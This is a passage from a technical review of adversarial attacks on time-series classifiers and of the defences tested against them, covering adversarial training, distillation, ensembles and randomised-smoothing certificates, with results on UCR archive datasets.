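| Half the measured noise level | 87.2% | 91.9% |
| Measured noise level | 79.4% | 86.2% |
| Twice the measured noise level | 39.2% | 57.8% |

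The last three rows give the share of windows on which PGD failed. The gain is largest at twice the noise level, where PGD still succeeded on 42% of windows. Ordinary accuracy also rose, by one window out of 296, and Fink and colleagues suggest that the perturbed examples helped by enlarging a small training set.

### The result against SGM

Pialla and colleagues report a much larger improvement. They doubled each training set by adding an SGM-perturbed copy of every series and trained InceptionTime on the result. SGM's success rate then fell on 122 of the 128 datasets, stayed the same on the other six, and reached zero on 72.

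They tested only SGM, the attack that had produced the training examples. They attribute the success to SGM's examples being so close to the originals that a network can easily learn to give both the same class. If they are right, the result may not extend to BIM or other attacks that make larger or rougher changes.

A smooth perturbation may still fool the networks even when SGM's success rate is zero, because SGM's fixed penalties on length and roughness can stop it before it reaches the decision boundary. Lowering those penalties until SGM succeeds again would show how much harder the networks had become to fool.

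The training was also simpler than in the formula above. Pialla and colleagues describe adding a fixed set of perturbed series, without searching for new ones as the network changed. It is unclear from their description whether they later ran SGM again on the retrained networks or reused perturbations computed for the old ones, which would be a weaker test.

### Other attacks on a retrained network

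*Lightweight Defense Against Adversarial Attacks in Time Series Classification* (Han, 2025, not the Han of the ECG study) reports a broader test. Han trained InceptionTime on the UCR archive with 40-step PGD and then ran six attacks, each limited to ±0.1 per point. SWAP, the only new one here, raises the second-ranked class just above the first. The table gives accuracies for the ordinary network, the retrained one and two other defences, distillation and an ensemble. Distillation trains a network on another network's softened probabilities. The ensemble averages six networks, four of which add random noise or zeros to their input.

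| Attack | No defence | PGD training | Distillation | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.3% | 80.7% | 80.8% | 83.9% |
| FGSM | 48.6% | 57.9% | 48.0% | 62.9% |
| BIM | 45.3% | 57.7% | 48.3% | 54.3% |
| PGD | 43.7% | 53.8% | 45.7% | 55.9% |
| Gradient Method | 47.8% | 55.6% | 57.9% | 56.1% |
| SWAP | 46.3% | 50.9% | 58.0% | 58.1% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 44.6% | 52.0% | 57.1% | 57.2% |

PGD training helped against all six attacks. It added 9 to 12 points against the three that, like PGD, follow the gradient's sign, and 5 to 8 points against the other three. On a ResNet tested on a subset of the archive, the gains were larger and almost equal, at 14 to 15 points for every attack. The protection therefore extends beyond the attack used in training, but none of these results comes close to those on the 72 datasets where no attack succeeded.

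All six attacks stay within ±0.1, so they search the same range of perturbations in different ways. The experiment doesn't test larger budgets or changes of timing. The modest gains on InceptionTime may also be due to training on perturbations that were too small. The PGD and BIM attacks ran for 1,000 steps of 0.0005. If training used the same step size, its 40 steps could move a point by only about 0.02, a fifth of what the attacks were allowed.

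Testing a defence against only one attack can be misleading. Distillation gains 12 points or more over no defence against SWAP or Carlini-Wagner, and beats adversarial training against either. But an attacker who can choose will use PGD, against which distillation is only 2 points better than no defence. When each network is judged by its worst result, adversarial training gains 7 points and the ensemble almost 11.

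The ensemble's figures may overstate its robustness. Han argues that the ensemble's random changes weaken the link between the attacker's gradient and the network's response, but Dong and colleagues note that researchers bypassed earlier defences that obstructed gradients. An attacker can average the gradient over many random draws, and Han doesn't describe any such attack.

Adversarial training also lowers accuracy and takes longer than ordinary training. *Score-Based Black-Box Adversarial Attack on Time Series Using Simulated Annealing Classification* lists both among the method's drawbacks. In Han's main experiment, accuracy fell by 1.6 points, but training took 22 times as long as for the ordinary network, compared with 6.5 times as long for the ensemble.

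### What a smoothing certificate promises

All these robustness figures depend on the attacks that someone happened to run. Randomised smoothing gives a guarantee against every perturbation up to a certain L2 size, as *RRISE* (2026) explains, whatever method produced it. The program makes many copies of a series, adds random noise with standard deviation σ to each, and returns the class that the network predicts most often. If that class has probability p_A under the noise, and the runner-up p_B, the certified radius is

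R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the point below which a standard normal variable falls with probability p. With σ = 0.4, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the radius is 0.51. No perturbation with a smaller L2 norm can change the smoothed prediction.

The program has to estimate these probabilities from samples, and *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) identifies the large number of samples required as a main drawback. Even if 1,000 noisy copies all receive the same class, the program can conclude with 99.9% confidence only that p_A is at least 0.993, which limits the radius to about 2.5σ.

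Dong and colleagues certified three kinds of network on six UCR datasets, using 1,000 noisy copies and a related formula for the radius. They added a stage that hides about a tenth of the time steps in five different ways and averages the five outputs, which makes the vote steadier. The table shows the results for InceptionTime with σ = 0.4. Its last column gives the L2 norm of a perturbation that moves every point by 0.1.

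| Dataset | Accuracy, plain smoothing | Average radius | Accuracy with hidden segments | Average radius | Every point moved by 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChlorineConcentration | 59.5% | 0.243 | 60.4% | 0.540 | 1.29 |
| CricketX | 83.1% | 0.814 | 81.5% | 0.874 | 1.73 |
| CBF | 100.0% | 0.979 | 100.0% | 0.979 | 1.13 |

On all three datasets, the average radius is too small to cover the usual clipping budget, but more noise can make it large enough. On CBF with σ = 0.8, plain smoothing reached an average radius of 1.58 with 99.7% accuracy. No attack limited to ±0.1 can succeed against a series with that radius. However, CBF was already among the hardest datasets to attack in 2019.

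ChlorineConcentration is harder to defend. PGD with an L2 budget of 0.25 succeeded on 98% of series against the ordinary network, 55% with plain smoothing and 26% with hidden segments. At a budget of 1.00, the rates were 100%, 96% and 87%. Raising σ to 1.6 increased the average radius to more than 3 but reduced accuracy to about 55%. These networks may be close to giving every series the same class, which would make the radius unlimited.

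Certification also has a limit that a better network could not remove, because a certificate guarantees that the prediction stays the same even where the true class changes. Belkhouja and Doppa found series from different classes of ChlorineConcentration within an L2 distance of 0.3 of each other. If one of them has a certified radius above 0.3, the other must receive the same class, so at least one of the two predictions is wrong.
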